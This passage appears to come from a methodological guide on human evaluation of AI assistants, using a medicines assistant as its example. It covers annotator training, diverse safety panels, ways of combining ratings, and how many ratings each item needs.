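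All these studies are about judging people. An examiner sees a performance once, while an annotator can reread a reply, so annotators may need less help noticing things and more help interpreting the rules. There is little direct evidence about AI outputs. Clark and colleagues (2021), in *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, asked people to distinguish text by GPT-3, an early language model, from human writing. Untrained people did no better than chance, and the best of three short kinds of training raised accuracy only to 55%. But guessing who wrote a text is quite different from checking a reply against written criteria. The training that seemed to help crowdworkers judge empathy is more relevant, but they weren't randomly assigned to it.

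Trained annotators may not label more accurately than an LLM. In *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (2026), a study of labelling evaluative language, an LLM was consistently more accurate than linguists in training and about as accurate as a senior researcher. But overall agreement was so low that the researchers considered neither the human nor the LLM labels reliable enough to train a classifier. They recommend checking for every new task whether the LLM outperforms trained non-experts. Somebody still has to decide the correct labels for that check.

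### When training teaches the wrong rule

Training moves annotators towards the gold ratings whether or not those ratings are right. In *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, Kraus and Kroll (2025) retell the story of researchers who sorted television programmes by how violent they were. The researchers focused on getting coders to agree and succeeded, but their scheme put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the action series *Walker, Texas Ranger*, a judgement few viewers would share.

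The same could easily happen with the medicines assistant. Suppose annotators keep disagreeing about what counts as a warning, so the rubric's author simplifies the kidney criterion to "mentions the kidneys". Annotators would then agree almost perfectly, but they would all pass a reply that wrongly says ibuprofen is gentle on the kidneys.

A wrong gold rating is worse than a wrong rule that everyone can read, because the test excludes the people who would have noticed the error. If a gold item passes a reply that recommends naproxen as a safer choice, a pharmacist who knows that naproxen carries the same risk loses a mark, and one who doesn't know gains one. With several such items, the company would be selecting annotators who know less.

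A gold rating can also make experts seem to agree more than they do. In the trial by Yeates and colleagues, the panel's final score for one borderline performance was 15 out of 27, but individual experts' scores ranged from 10 to 21. An average like this is a reasonable reference point for research, but it would be unfair as a gold item because an annotator could match one of the experts exactly and still be marked wrong. If qualified people still disagree about a reply after discussing it, the reply belongs in the training discussion, not the test.

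Annotators can also learn to imitate their trainer, for example by failing long replies because the trainer dislikes them. *Evaluating Feedback Focus and Pedagogical Adaptivity in LLM-Generated Feedback on Student Writing* (2026) shows how this could distort a result. A third annotator joined two others and trained by labelling 60 pieces of feedback from earlier pilot rounds. One of the original two acted as trainer, and the pair resolved their disagreements through discussion. All three annotators then labelled 100 pieces, and the majority label became the standard for testing LLMs. The training was careful by the field's standards, but if the new annotator picked up the trainer's habits, the trainer in effect had two of the three votes. A trainer who doesn't vote would avoid this problem. The company can also have a second pharmacist, not involved in the training, set the correct ratings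 for part of the final test. If annotators do well on the trainer's items but badly on the second pharmacist's, they have probably learned the trainer's preferences.

#### Recording reasons and allowing challenges

Every gold item should come with a written reason as well as a rating, so that annotators can apply the reasoning to replies with different wording. For a reply that says "Ibuprofen may interact with lisinopril", the record might read, "This fails on kidney risk because the patient learns that there is an interaction but not what it could do. It would pass if it added that the combination can harm the kidneys." The record also needs the same details as an entry in the log of rulings, plus the name of the person who settled the rating.

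Reasons also affect whether annotators accept a gold rating. The examiners Edwards and colleagues interviewed felt uncomfortable when their scores differed from the panel's. Some changed their minds, but others were inclined to dismiss the panel's score, especially if the explanation didn't convince them or they doubted the panel's expertise. An experienced pharmacist could likewise dismiss an unexplained gold rating, following it during the test but returning to old habits afterwards.

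Some annotators who object to a gold rating will be right, so they need a way to challenge it. Someone other than the person who set the rating should decide the challenge and record the decision. If the challenge succeeds, the company should correct the item and regrade every test that included it, since the company may have turned away a good annotator because of the error. It should also review any item that several otherwise accurate annotators miss, even if no one complains, because the gold rating may well be wrong.

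### Training people to give their own view

Patients who rate the assistant's tone need a different kind of training. They should understand the question, know which end of the scale is good, read the whole reply, and be able to use the screen. Disagreement from failures at any of these is noise, which training should reduce as much as possible. Training should not try to change how much bluntness a patient will tolerate, because that is what the evaluator wants to measure. Kraus and Kroll warn against trying to define such concepts exhaustively and suggest relying on the understanding people already have.

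Much of the procedure for pharmacists would therefore do harm here. A group discussion before rating, for example, would let confident patients influence the others. Even unscored examples carry some risk, because they can shift how people judge what comes next. Patients can practise on factual questions like those used in screening, and the trainer can correct those answers freely. If they need to practise with the tone scale, the trainer should check only that they used it as they meant to. The trainer should correct a patient who gives a reply 1 out of 5 and explains that it was lovely, because that patient has reversed the scale, but should accept a 1 from a patient who thought the reply sounded like a telling-off, even if everyone else gave it a 5.

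Researchers in medical education are debating whether even expert examiners should learn to give the same scores. *'Rater training' re-imagined for work-based assessment in medical education* (2023) questions agreement and accuracy as the goals of training, and Thampy and colleagues point out that stricter scores after training could mean either that examiners have moved closer to the standard or that they have suppressed legitimate professional judgement. For a criterion with a policy behind it, such as when to send a patient to urgent care, the company does need pharmacists to reach the same verdict. But it can also ask them to record separately any case where they think the policy leads to the wrong answer, so that the ratings stay consistent and the people who set the policy still hear about disagreements.

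## Assembling a diverse panel for toxicity, safety and fairness

Suppose a patient who takes methadone, a treatment for opioid addiction, asks the medicines assistant what to take for back pain. The assistant recommends a suitable painkiller, then adds that people with a history of addiction often exaggerate their pain. A pharmacist can check the recommendation. But whether the added comment demeans these patients depends on how they react to it, and a pharmacist who has never had an addiction can only guess. One patient wouldn't be enough either, because others in treatment may react differently. The evaluator needs a panel with enough people from the groups a reply could hurt.

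The same is true of toxicity, which usually means language rude or hateful enough to make people leave a conversation. It is also true of much of what developers call safety and fairness, but not of safety questions with a correct answer, such as whether a drug dose is dangerous.

### What large panels have found

Most evaluations collect three to five ratings per item, which is too few to compare groups of raters. For *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) recruited 123 people in the United States, with quotas for age and for race or ethnicity, to judge 350 conversations in which testers had tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something unsafe. Everyone judged every conversation on 16 safety criteria. After the researchers dropped 19 people for poor-quality work, each conversation had ratings from 104 people.

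In one conversation, the user suggested looking for "the lynching tree", and the chatbot replied, "Great! I will be here when you return!" *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) reports that 70% of the 23 Black annotators called this unsafe, compared with 36% of the 25 White annotators. A majority vote of three annotators would call it unsafe about 78% of the time if all three were Black, and 30% if all three were White. The researchers chose this conversation as an illustration, so a gap this large is probably not typical.

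Homan and colleagues also analysed 990 more conversations, judged by people in the US and India, bringing the total to 252 annotators. They used a multilevel model, which gives each annotator and conversation its own baseline, so that a few strict people or shocking conversations don't look like a difference between groups. With other traits held constant, neither race nor gender alone had a clear effect on safety ratings, but some combinations did. South Asian women were more likely than White annotators to report a problem, while East Asian women were an estimated 53.5% less likely than White men to rate a conversation unsafe. An evaluator who compared only "Asian" with "White" annotators could miss both effects, because they would partly cancel out.

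Other results from this analysis are less reliable. The paper gives conflicting results for age. In one place, older annotators gave fewer "safe" ratings, and in another, younger annotators were more likely to choose "unsafe". Indigenous annotators without education beyond high school were an estimated 3.12 times as likely as White annotators to report unsafe content. But only ten annotators were Indigenous, and the 95% interval runs from 0.79 to 15.71, so the data are compatible with no difference.

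#### Judging insults to one's own group

People outside a group can overestimate or underestimate how insulting its members find a post. For *ModelCitizens*, Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025) collected ratings of 6,822 posts about eight groups, including Muslims, women and Jewish people. One language model wrote the posts, and another added surrounding comments to many of them. For each post, three people from the group it mentioned (the ingroup) and three from outside it (the outgroup) rated how toxic it would be to that group. Outgroup annotators rated posts about Asian people less toxic than ingroup annotators did, but they rated posts about Black people, LGBTQ people and women more toxic. Telling the other annotators to be stricter therefore can't make up for a missing group.

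The ingroup and outgroup disagreed on 27.5% of posts, but some of this is chance. If 20% of people in each group would call a given post toxic, a majority vote of three annotators from either group would label it toxic 10.4% of the time. The two groups' votes would then differ 18.6% of the time (2 × 0.104 × 0.896), even though the groups have identical views. The direction of the differences is better evidence than the 27.5% because it is based on thousands of ratings for each group.

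Differences were much smaller in *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (Goyal, Rosen and colleagues, 2022). Three pools of US annotators, one African American, one LGBTQ, and a control pool that was neither, rated 25,500 comments from news sites. The researchers had selected two thirds of the comments because they mentioned African American or LGBTQ people. Each pool gave every comment five ratings. The control pool's odds of rating a comment toxic were about 4% lower than the LGBTQ pool's and not significantly different from the African American pool's. The largest gap was for threats, where the control pool's odds were 29% lower than the African American pool's, while for insults they were 7% higher.

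Disagreements in opposite directions cancel out in these averages. On about 12% of comments, the control pool's average toxicity score was at least one point higher or lower than a specialised pool's on a four-point scale. Of these comments, 71% mentioned an identity, compared with about half of those on which the pools agreed exactly. This suggests identity matters, though comments about identity may also divide people within every group, which would make five-person averages less stable.

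Experts on prejudice cannot safely replace the people affected. Goyal and colleagues cite a study in which a classifier trained on expert labels flagged tweets in language associated with Black users as sexist nearly twice as often as tweets in language associated with White users.

### How little a group average says about one person

The largest study of images and text gives a sense of how much groups overlap. For *Whose View of Safety?* (2025), Rastogi, Teh and colleagues recruited 637 people in 30 groups, formed by crossing two genders, three age bands and five ethnicities. Participants rated 1,000 images, each shown with the prompt that had produced it, on how harmful they found the image and how harmful they thought others would find it. The table combines the study's comparisons with average scores from an earlier paper on the project, *Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal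 Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2024).

| Groups compared | Average harm to self (0 to 4) | Chance that someone from the first group gives the higher score |
|---|---|---|
| Black and White | 1.20 and 0.77 | 57% |
| Women and men | 1.08 and 0.85 | 55% |
| Gen Z (18 to 27) and Gen X (44 and over) | 0.97 and 0.96 | 50.3% |

If the groups were identical, the last column would show 50%. The largest ethnic difference in the study is between Black and White annotators, but a randomly chosen Black annotator gives a higher score than a randomly chosen White one only 57% of the time. If both groups' scores followed bell curves of equal width, their averages would be a quarter of a standard deviation apart, and group membership would explain only about 1.5% of the variation in scores. The rest would be variation within the groups.

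Inferring a person's view from the average of their group is called the *ecological fallacy*. In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) tested whether demographic traits help predict how individuals rate toxicity. They trained three kinds of model using 111,780 ratings by 5,002 people. The first learned each annotator's habits from that person's other ratings. The second also learned what annotators of the same gender, age, education or sexual orientation had in common. The third used randomly assigned groups instead. The real groups gave no significant improvement over random groups or no groups. For men, for example, accuracy scores (F1, out of 100) were 67.7 with real groups, 67.6 with random groups and 68.0 without groups.

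This is strong evidence against treating annotators as representatives of a demographic type, but it doesn't make a diverse panel pointless. The first model used each person's ratings of other comments, which may reflect any effect of that person's background. An evaluator recruiting strangers doesn't have those ratings. The study also left out race and used a broad mixture of toxic comments. Orlikowski and colleagues expect group traits to matter more when the comments are about the groups being compared.

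Groups that differ little on average can also differ greatly on particular items. Rastogi and colleagues simulated five-person panels and looked for images that one group would usually flag and everyone else would usually pass. Among the 450 images chosen for possible bias, they found between 24 and 28 such images each for South Asian, Latinx and Black panels, so changing who was on the panel reversed the verdict on roughly one image in 18. The rate would be lower for ordinary images, because the researchers had chosen ones that divided earlier annotators. But a company that releases a product to millions of people may care a great deal about a few replies that one group finds demeaning.

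Some disagreement comes from raters' own inconsistency rather than their viewpoints. In *The Reasonable Effectiveness of Diverse Evaluation Data*, Aroyo, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2023) collected 40 ratings of each of 990 chatbot conversations and repeated the exercise four months later. About a quarter of the conversations received nearly equal numbers of "safe" and "unsafe" votes. Nineteen people took part both times, and 11 of them contradicted their own earlier answers at least ten times, one of them 3,199 times. A difference between two groups is convincing only if it is larger than such inconsistency would produce.

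A trait that matters for one question may not matter for another. Age made almost no difference to judgements of harmful images, but it made the most difference to which chatbots people preferred in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026). In that study, 23,404 people in the US and UK talked to pairs of chatbots and chose the one they preferred. Among the 28 models tested, a model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by an average of 2.8 places, compared with 1.3 for ethnicity and 1.5 for politics. One Mistral model came second among British adults under 35 and tenth among those aged 55 and over. Many of the lower-ranked models were too close to separate, so some of these differences are probably noise. The authors work for Prolific, which supplied the participants and sells access to such panels.

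### When a majority outvotes the people affected

Recruiting a diverse panel achieves little if the evaluator then takes a majority vote. Suppose 100 people judge the assistant's remark about exaggerated pain, and 20 of them have been in treatment for addiction. If 80% of those 20 find the remark demeaning, but only 20% of the other 80 do, the total is 32 people (16 from each group), so the evaluator records the remark as harmless. A larger panel would only make this verdict more certain, as with the ratings of respectful tone.

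The evaluator has several alternatives, and they give different answers with the same ratings.

| Method | Result for the remark | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 32% object, so it passes | Hides who objects |
| Weight each group by its share of users, if 5% of users are in treatment | 23% object, so it passes | A small group counts for even less |
| Give both groups equal weight | 50% object, a tie | Somebody has to justify the weights |
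| Report each group separately | 80% and 20% object | Somebody still has to decide |
| Choose a jury of 12, with eight seats for people in treatment | 60% of jurors expected to object, so it probably fails | The choice of seats largely decides the verdict |

Weighting a panel by population is useful for measuring what users as a whole prefer. Petrova and colleagues, for example, adjusted their rankings to match the US and UK censuses. But population weighting is a poor way to detect harm to a minority, because it makes the panel resemble a population in which that minority is outnumbered.

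The jury method comes from *Jury Learning* (Gordon et al., 2022). As Orlikowski and colleagues describe it, the model predicts how individual annotators would rate a comment, and the user chooses a jury and combines the predicted ratings. Its main advantage is that the user has to state who is on the jury. Every evaluation that combines ratings into one verdict has a jury, but its composition usually depends on who happened to sign up. If a company has to write down that eight of 12 seats go to people in treatment for addiction, others can question that number.

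Being open about the jury's makeup doesn't make it easy to choose. In this example, the remark fails only if people in treatment hold more than half the seats. A company could reasonably give them that many, because the remark is about them. But if it allocates the seats after seeing the ratings, it can get whichever verdict it wants. Predicted jurors are also less reliable than real ones, particularly for groups with few people in the data.

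For the medicines assistant, the best default is to report each affected group's results separately and to decide in advance what will trigger a review. The company could, for example, review any reply that most members of an affected group find demeaning. A review is better than an automatic fail, because patients may object to something they need to hear. If people who take opioids dislike a warning about dependence, the company should reword the warning but keep it.

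Such a rule needs a short list of groups and enough people in each. Suppose a company instead checks 30 groups of five people, and every person has a 20% chance of objecting to a particular reply. Even though no group is more sensitive than another, there is an 83% chance that a majority of at least one group will object, so the company would end up reviewing most such replies.

### Recruiting and looking after the panel

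The design follows from these problems.

1. **Name the groups a reply could hurt.** The evaluator should start from the product's likely harms, complaints and advice from patient organisations, not from the categories a recruitment platform happens to offer. The three large studies of chatbot conversations, images and chatbot preferences set quotas for traits such as age and ethnicity, but none set one for disability. Yet *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), an audit of how language models respond to harmful prompts, found that models were often much more vulnerable to attacks on disabled people than to attacks on prominent racial and religious groups. For the medicines assistant, people who take drugs for addiction, mental illness, HIV or obesity probably matter more than an exact match to the census.

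2. **Set quotas that give each group enough people.** A group that makes up 2% of users would have two members in a representative panel of 100, so the evaluator has to recruit more of them. Quotas for combinations of traits are useful but expensive, because the number of groups multiplies. Rastogi and colleagues needed 23 to 25 people in each of 30 groups. A company should probably use combinations only where it has a specific reason, such as complaints from older women.

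3. **Balance the groups on every item.** If people in treatment are 20% of a large panel and each reply goes to five people at random, a third of replies will have no rating from anyone in treatment (0.8⁵ = 0.33). The software that distributes the replies should therefore reserve places for each group. If money is short, Homan and colleagues recommend having each person rate fewer items and collecting more ratings per item.

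4. **Record people's backgrounds with their consent.** People should describe themselves and be free to decline. Goyal and colleagues told annotators that their identities determined which pool they joined, and the recruitment company kept the personal details, so the researchers saw only pseudonyms. This matters even more with addiction or HIV, where a leak could cost somebody a job. Very small groups shouldn't appear in published results, because readers might work out who the members are.

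5. **Remove careless annotators without removing dissenters.** Homan and colleagues flagged people who disagreed with others unusually often, though they inspected each person's answers before excluding anyone. Disagreement is a risky signal in a study of disagreement, since the only member of a small group may look like an outlier. Failed attention checks, implausible speed and identical answers throughout are safer signals. Goyal and colleagues also kept ambiguous comments about the groups they were studying out of the screening test, so that it wouldn't teach annotators the "right" reaction.

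6. **Protect people from distress.** This kind of panel asks people to read insults about themselves, so the burden falls most heavily on those whose judgement the evaluator most needs. Goyal and colleagues limited comments that software had scored as likely to be toxic to 30% of the total and gave annotators a chatroom for support. Rastogi and colleagues hid each image until the annotator chose to view or skip it. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), a study of safety training in many languages, used a content warning, a limit on session length, the right to skip or stop, and a pointer to counselling.

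Looking after annotators includes paying them. The participants in *How I Aligned Your Model* were unpaid volunteers, and the study received only one or two submissions per language, too few to show how speakers of any one language differ. Rastogi and colleagues paid $22.50 for a session that took 37 minutes on average, or about $36 an hour.

Having a language model imitate the groups would avoid the cost and the distress, but the evidence for it is weak. When Rastogi and colleagues told a small model which demographic group to represent, its ratings had an average correlation of 0.23 with that group's, compared with 0.02 without this information. Current models would probably do better, but a company would need ratings from real members of each group to find out.

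### Who writes the standard and who applies it

A company can include diverse views when it writes a standard, when annotators apply it, or both. Once patients have explained why the remark about exaggerated pain is insulting, the company can add a rule that replies must not suggest that any group of patients tends to lie or exaggerate. Trained annotators from any background can then apply the rule to thousands of replies (prescriptive annotation), so people in treatment don't have to read the same insult again. Hiring annotators from many backgrounds is much less useful if the company wrote the policy without consulting the people it affects, because annotators trained to follow a policy will have little room to draw on their backgrounds in their ratings.

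No safety policy covers every case. In the study of images, annotators trained on a safety policy often passed images that the diverse panel considered biased. The researchers didn't record the trained annotators' backgrounds, so the cause could be the policy, the annotators, or both. For chatbot conversations, though, Rastogi and colleagues (2024) note that the expert labels leaned more towards "unsafe" than the diverse panel's ratings did. A company should therefore regularly show a diverse panel a sample of replies that its trained annotators passed and some that they failed, and use the disagreements to revise the policy.

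#### Asking the public for criteria

Several projects have asked people outside AI companies to help write the standards. In *OpenAI x DFT*, an earlier trial funded by OpenAI, 500 people chosen to represent the US population considered how a chatbot should handle divisive requests, such as one for advice about abortion. At an event described in *Practitioner Voices Summit* (2026), teachers wrote their own rubrics for AI tools. The organisers encouraged them to include their personal values, ask whether they could notice each criterion, and revise their drafts after talking to a partner.

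In OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four possible responses to each of up to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects. A language model ranked the same responses according to the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. People agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time, and the disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The 80% is hard to interpret because OpenAI had trained the model partly on human preferences, so some of the agreement may come from that training instead of the Model Spec.

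OpenAI adopted some of the changes that the results suggested, postponed others, and rejected some for reasons of principle or feasibility. It didn't check the final proposals with the participants, whose role was therefore advisory. All of them could read English, and a third lived in the US. *Value pluralism and AI value alignment* argues that such collective efforts can fall short of democratic legitimacy. That objection is fair if a company claims to be carrying out the public's wishes, but weaker if the company is using the public to find problems its own staff have missed.

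The participants also rated and wrote criteria for what a good response to each prompt should contain. Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *CoVal*, published about 15,000 of these criteria for 986 prompts. Some of them conflict. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion says to leave out moral or religious commentary unless the user asks for it, and another says to include relevant Islamic context. The researchers also produced a shorter version with up to four highly rated, compatible criteria per prompt. For the Senegal question, this version has no criterion about religion. The researchers acknowledge that the short version often reflects the dominant views among the participants, so a rubric, like a majority vote, can leave out the minority's views.

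Even the full list requires choices about whose views count. When the list is used for scoring, each criterion's weight is its average rating multiplied by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. A criterion that one person wrote and rated 10 counts as much as one that 16 people rated 5 on average. This weighting protects unusual concerns but also gives a lot of influence to anyone who feels strongly.

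Hitzig and colleagues tested the criteria on new responses to 140 of the prompts. When two responses had different scores, individuals preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60% of the time. The scores matched the crowd's combined ranking on about 75% of pairs. A company should report both figures, because agreement with the combined ranking doesn't show how much individuals disagree. The same is true when an LLM judge is scored against a majority vote.

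A company that collects criteria from patients in this way should record the ones it leaves out, why it left them out and, where consent allows, which group proposed them. If people in addiction treatment later complain about a reply, the company can then check whether that group had already asked for a rule against it.

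## Dividing the budget between outputs and ratings

Suppose a company can pay for 1,000 ratings of an AI assistant that answers patients' questions about medicines. It could have one person rate each of 1,000 replies, five people rate each of 200, or twenty people rate each of 50. One rating per reply covers the most questions, but every verdict depends on one person. Twenty ratings per reply show how people's reactions to each reply vary, but 50 replies can't cover much of what patients ask.

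Papers recommend different numbers of ratings per item, mostly because they measure different things. One proves that a single rating per item is best for comparing two classifiers, while another finds that the best number is usually more than ten.

### One label each on more items

Suppose the company wants to know which of two LLM judges is better at passing and failing replies, and compares their verdicts with pharmacists' labels, some of which are wrong. It will usually learn more by having one pharmacist label each reply than by having several label each of a smaller set and taking the majority verdict. *Don't Label Twice* (Dorner and Hardt, 2024) proves this for comparing two binary classifiers, such as pass/fail judges, provided the budget is large enough.

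For example, suppose one judge is correct on 85% of replies and the other on 80%. Suppose also that each pharmacist's label is correct 80% of the time and that all mistakes are independent. The table applies Dorner and Hardt's model to 1,000 labels. The standard error is the typical size of the random error in the better judge's measured lead.

| Design | Correct labels after voting | Better judge's expected lead | Standard error of the lead | Chance of picking the better judge |
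|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 replies, one label each | 80% | 3.0 points | 1.7 points | 96% |
| 200 replies, five labels each | 94% | 4.4 points | 3.8 points | 86% |
| 50 replies, twenty labels each | Over 99% | 5.0 points | 7.6 points | 70% |

Wrong labels make the two judges look more alike, but they don't favour the worse one. Voting removes most of the wrong labels and so increases the better judge's expected lead. But it also leaves fewer replies, so the lead varies more by chance, and this outweighs the benefit of better labels.

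If each label is right with probability *q*, taking the majority of three labels multiplies the expected lead by 1 + 2*q*(1 − *q*), which is never more than 1.5. Using the same number of labels on three times as many replies, with one label each, divides the random error by √3, or about 1.73. This argument for single labels is approximate, and the full proof covers only sufficiently large budgets. For smaller budgets, Dorner and Hardt calculated the exact probabilities for nearly five billion combinations of settings and found that single labels were consistently best.

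The theorem also needs several assumptions:

- **Labels are independent, and more likely right than wrong on every item.** This fails if most annotators accept "talk to your doctor if you have concerns" as an adequate warning.
- **Label errors don't favour the worse classifier.** They might if the company had trained the worse judge on the same annotators' labels, because it could have learned their mistakes. A related condition limits how unevenly the errors may fall on items where only one classifier is right.
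- **New items cost little.** Another reply from the assistant costs almost nothing, but if a pharmacist has to write new criteria for every question, a second rating of an old reply may be much cheaper than a new item.

Single labels can identify the better judge while badly understating its accuracy. In the example, the judge that is right about 85% of replies would match only 71% of the labels (0.85 × 0.8 + 0.15 × 0.2). Dorner and Hardt therefore make an exception for evaluations that need a precise accuracy figure. They also recommend having several people label a small sample first, to expose problems with the instructions or the choice of annotators.

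The theorem is about classifiers, not people rating two assistants' replies, but evidence from machine translation supports the same conclusion. In *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) had three professional translators rate every translation, producing nearly 140,000 ratings. They simulated smaller evaluations by sampling from these ratings. Rating each translation once gave more repeatable rankings than rating translations of half as many documents twice.

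### When disagreement is part of the result

Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2026) seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *Forest vs Tree*. They found that evaluations that account for disagreement often need no more than 1,000 ratings in total and usually work best with more than ten per item.

The researchers simulated evaluations in which one model was built to be better. For each item, the simulator sets a probability for each possible answer, such as a 70% chance that a person calls a comment toxic. It draws both the human ratings and model A's answers from these probabilities, so A's answers match the distribution of human ratings. It draws model B's answers from the same probabilities with random noise mixed in. The researchers then checked whether a statistical test detected that A was better. They tried totals from 100 to 50,000 ratings, with 1 to 500 ratings per item.

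They fitted the simulator to toxicity ratings of 107,620 social media comments, the DICES safety ratings of chatbot conversations, offensiveness ratings by people in 21 countries (D3code), and answers to two questions about job-related tweets.

The best design depended mainly on the metric used to score the models. *Accuracy* checks whether a model's most common answer matches people's. *Total variation* measures how much the model's whole distribution of answers differs from people's. If 60% of patients find a reply respectful and a model predicts 90%, the model has the right majority answer, but its total variation is |0.9 − 0.6| + |0.1 − 0.4| = 0.6.

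The table shows the smallest budget at which the test detected the difference, and the number of ratings per item that gave the clearest result at that budget.

| Data | Accuracy: total ratings | Accuracy: ratings per item | Total variation: total ratings | Total variation: ratings per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 2,500 | 1 | 1,000 | 120 |
| DICES | 1,000 | 1 | 500 | 80 |
| D3code | 2,500 | 2 | 1,000 | 140 |
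| Job tweets, 5 possible answers | 250 | 1 | 250 | 40 |
| Job tweets, 12 possible answers | 500 | 100 | 250 | 240 |

For accuracy, one or two ratings per item were best in four of the five cases, as Dorner and Hardt's theorem would suggest. The exception had 12 possible answers, while the theorem covers only two. In further simulations with invented data, the best number of ratings per item for accuracy was one with two possible answers, ten with five, and 80 with 12. Needing fewer ratings per item is another advantage of pass/fail criteria.

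Total variation needs more ratings per item because one rating can't show disagreement between raters. If only one patient rates a reply, the data will show either 100% approval or 0%.

The two papers therefore conflict much less than their headlines suggest. Korn and Welty (2026) explain their team's results the same way in *Building better AI benchmarks*, saying that more items help to match the majority and more raters help to capture the range of opinion. They also argue that the usual one to five ratings per item often give too little breadth and depth.

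Evaluators shouldn't copy the large numbers of ratings per item for total variation, though. With 1,000 ratings and 120 per item, an evaluation covers about eight items, and with 250 ratings and 240 per item it covers one. So few items are enough in the simulation because model B gets the same proportion of noise on every item. A real assistant may answer well about ibuprofen and badly about methadone, and a test of eight questions could easily miss that.

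The best number of ratings per item also depends on the statistical goal. When Pandita and colleagues looked for the narrowest confidence interval for total variation, instead of the clearest test result, the best number was between one and eight on the real datasets.

*Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) gives another reason to limit the number of ratings per item. On three datasets of emotion labels, a second additional rating of an item improved predictions of the panel's votes about a third as much as the first. Spreading a fixed budget across more items also beat concentrating it on fewer in all 15 comparisons, and the difference was statistically significant in 14.

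### Counting annotators as well as ratings

The total budget depends heavily on how different the models are and how the evaluator scores them. Homan, Korn and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, used a similar simulator for numerical ratings. Even with 1,000 items, they needed at least 25 ratings per item, or 25,000 in total, to detect which model came closer to people's average ratings. The two studies defined the difference between models differently, so their totals aren't directly comparable.

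Extra ratings per item helped most when the score used the size of each model's error. Extra items helped more when the score only counted how often one model came closer than the other. Homan and colleagues explain that this is because small changes in the ratings often don't change which model wins on an item.

Both simulators treat ratings of different items as independent, but real annotators rate many items and bring the same habits to all of them. Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, therefore resampled real ratings while keeping track of who gave them. In the toxicity data, the same people rated all 20 comments in a batch. The accuracy test appeared to need 500 ratings when the researchers ignored the batches, but 2,500 when they accounted for them.

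Keeping track of who rated what also had a large effect on DICES. With a smaller difference between the models, the test detected a difference in accuracy at 25,000 ratings when the researchers ignored who the annotators were, but detected none even at 50,000 when they tracked them. With the larger difference between models and a score based on average error, tracking annotators raised the best number of people per item from 40 to 100, the highest number they tried.

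This paper also complicates the simple rule for accuracy. The best number of ratings per item was still one for toxicity, but it was 40 for DICES and 100 for D3code. These results don't contradict the theorem, because it assumes that each classifier gives one fixed verdict per item, while in these simulations each model gives as many answers as there are annotators and the most common one is used. The low number for toxicity may also reflect the data, which had only five raters per comment. When the researchers cut DICES to five raters, its results looked similar to those for toxicity.

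### What one annotator's leniency does to a score

The number of annotators matters even if the company only wants a pass rate, because one physician's leniency affects every reply that physician rates.

Estimates from *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* show how large this effect can be. The variance between physicians' general levels of leniency was 0.0043, and the variance left after accounting for physicians and criteria was 0.1477. If each case gets one rating, then:

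variance of the pass rate = 0.0043 / number of physicians + 0.1477 / number of cases

The standard error is the square root of this variance. The paper doesn't make this calculation, which assumes fixed criteria, independent cases, and the same number of cases for each physician.

| Physicians | Cases in total | Standard error of the pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 6.8 points |
| 1 | 5,000 | 6.6 points |
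| 5 | 500 (100 each) | 3.4 points |
| 10 | 500 (50 each) | 2.7 points |

Dividing the original 500 cases among five physicians halves the error without adding any ratings, whereas having one physician rate ten times as many cases barely reduces it.

The overall pass rate in the study was 77%. With one physician rating 500 cases, the 95% interval around it runs from about 64% to 90%. An evaluator who ignored the physician's leniency would calculate a standard error of only 1.7 points, a quarter of the correct figure.

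Differences in leniency explained only 2.4% of the variation in HealthBench ratings, so leniency has little influence on a single rating. It matters more to one physician's average over 500 cases, because the other influences mostly average out while the physician's leniency stays the same.

The experts should mostly rate different cases. If all five rated the same 100 cases, the standard error would be about 3.8 points instead of 3.4, because the evaluation would cover fewer cases. A small overlap is still useful, because without it the company can't easily tell whether an expert with a low pass rate is strict or happened to receive worse replies.

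These figures may not apply to pharmacists using a more precise rubric. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) recommends running a small pilot to estimate how much each source of variation contributes, then projecting the standard error of the planned design. The pilot needs more than two or three annotators, because so few would give a very unreliable estimate of how much annotators differ.

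### Why leniency matters less in a comparison

If a lenient pharmacist rates two versions of the assistant, both scores rise, but the difference between them changes much less. If one physician rates both versions' replies to the same 500 questions, and leniency raises both pass rates equally, the leniency cancels out and the HealthBench figures give a standard error of about 2.4 points for the difference. If a different physician rates each version, the standard error is about 9.6 points, so a ten-point lead could easily come from the choice of physicians.

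Similarly, using the same questions helps because a hard question tends to lower both versions' scores. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) therefore recommends analysing the difference on each question instead of treating the two scores as separate. The standard error could then be below 2.4 points.

Riley and colleagues compared assigning translations to raters at random with having one translator rate every system's version of a document. For English to German, the second method roughly doubled the chance that a repeated evaluation would confirm all the significant differences between systems. If an evaluator has already assigned the work badly, they weakly recommend rescaling each rater's scores to the same average and spread. This removes differences in how strict the raters are, but if one rater happened to receive worse outputs, it would hide that too.

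Leniency doesn't always cancel out. A pharmacist may be lenient about one particular fault, such as telling patients to see a doctor only "if you have concerns". If the new version makes that mistake more often, the comparison will be biased in its favour. And a pharmacist who passes nearly everything will see little difference between any two versions. Riley and colleagues also warn that a more repeatable ranking could be further from the true one. An expert could prefer the same version every time because of a personal taste that patients don't share.

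### Choosing a design for the purpose

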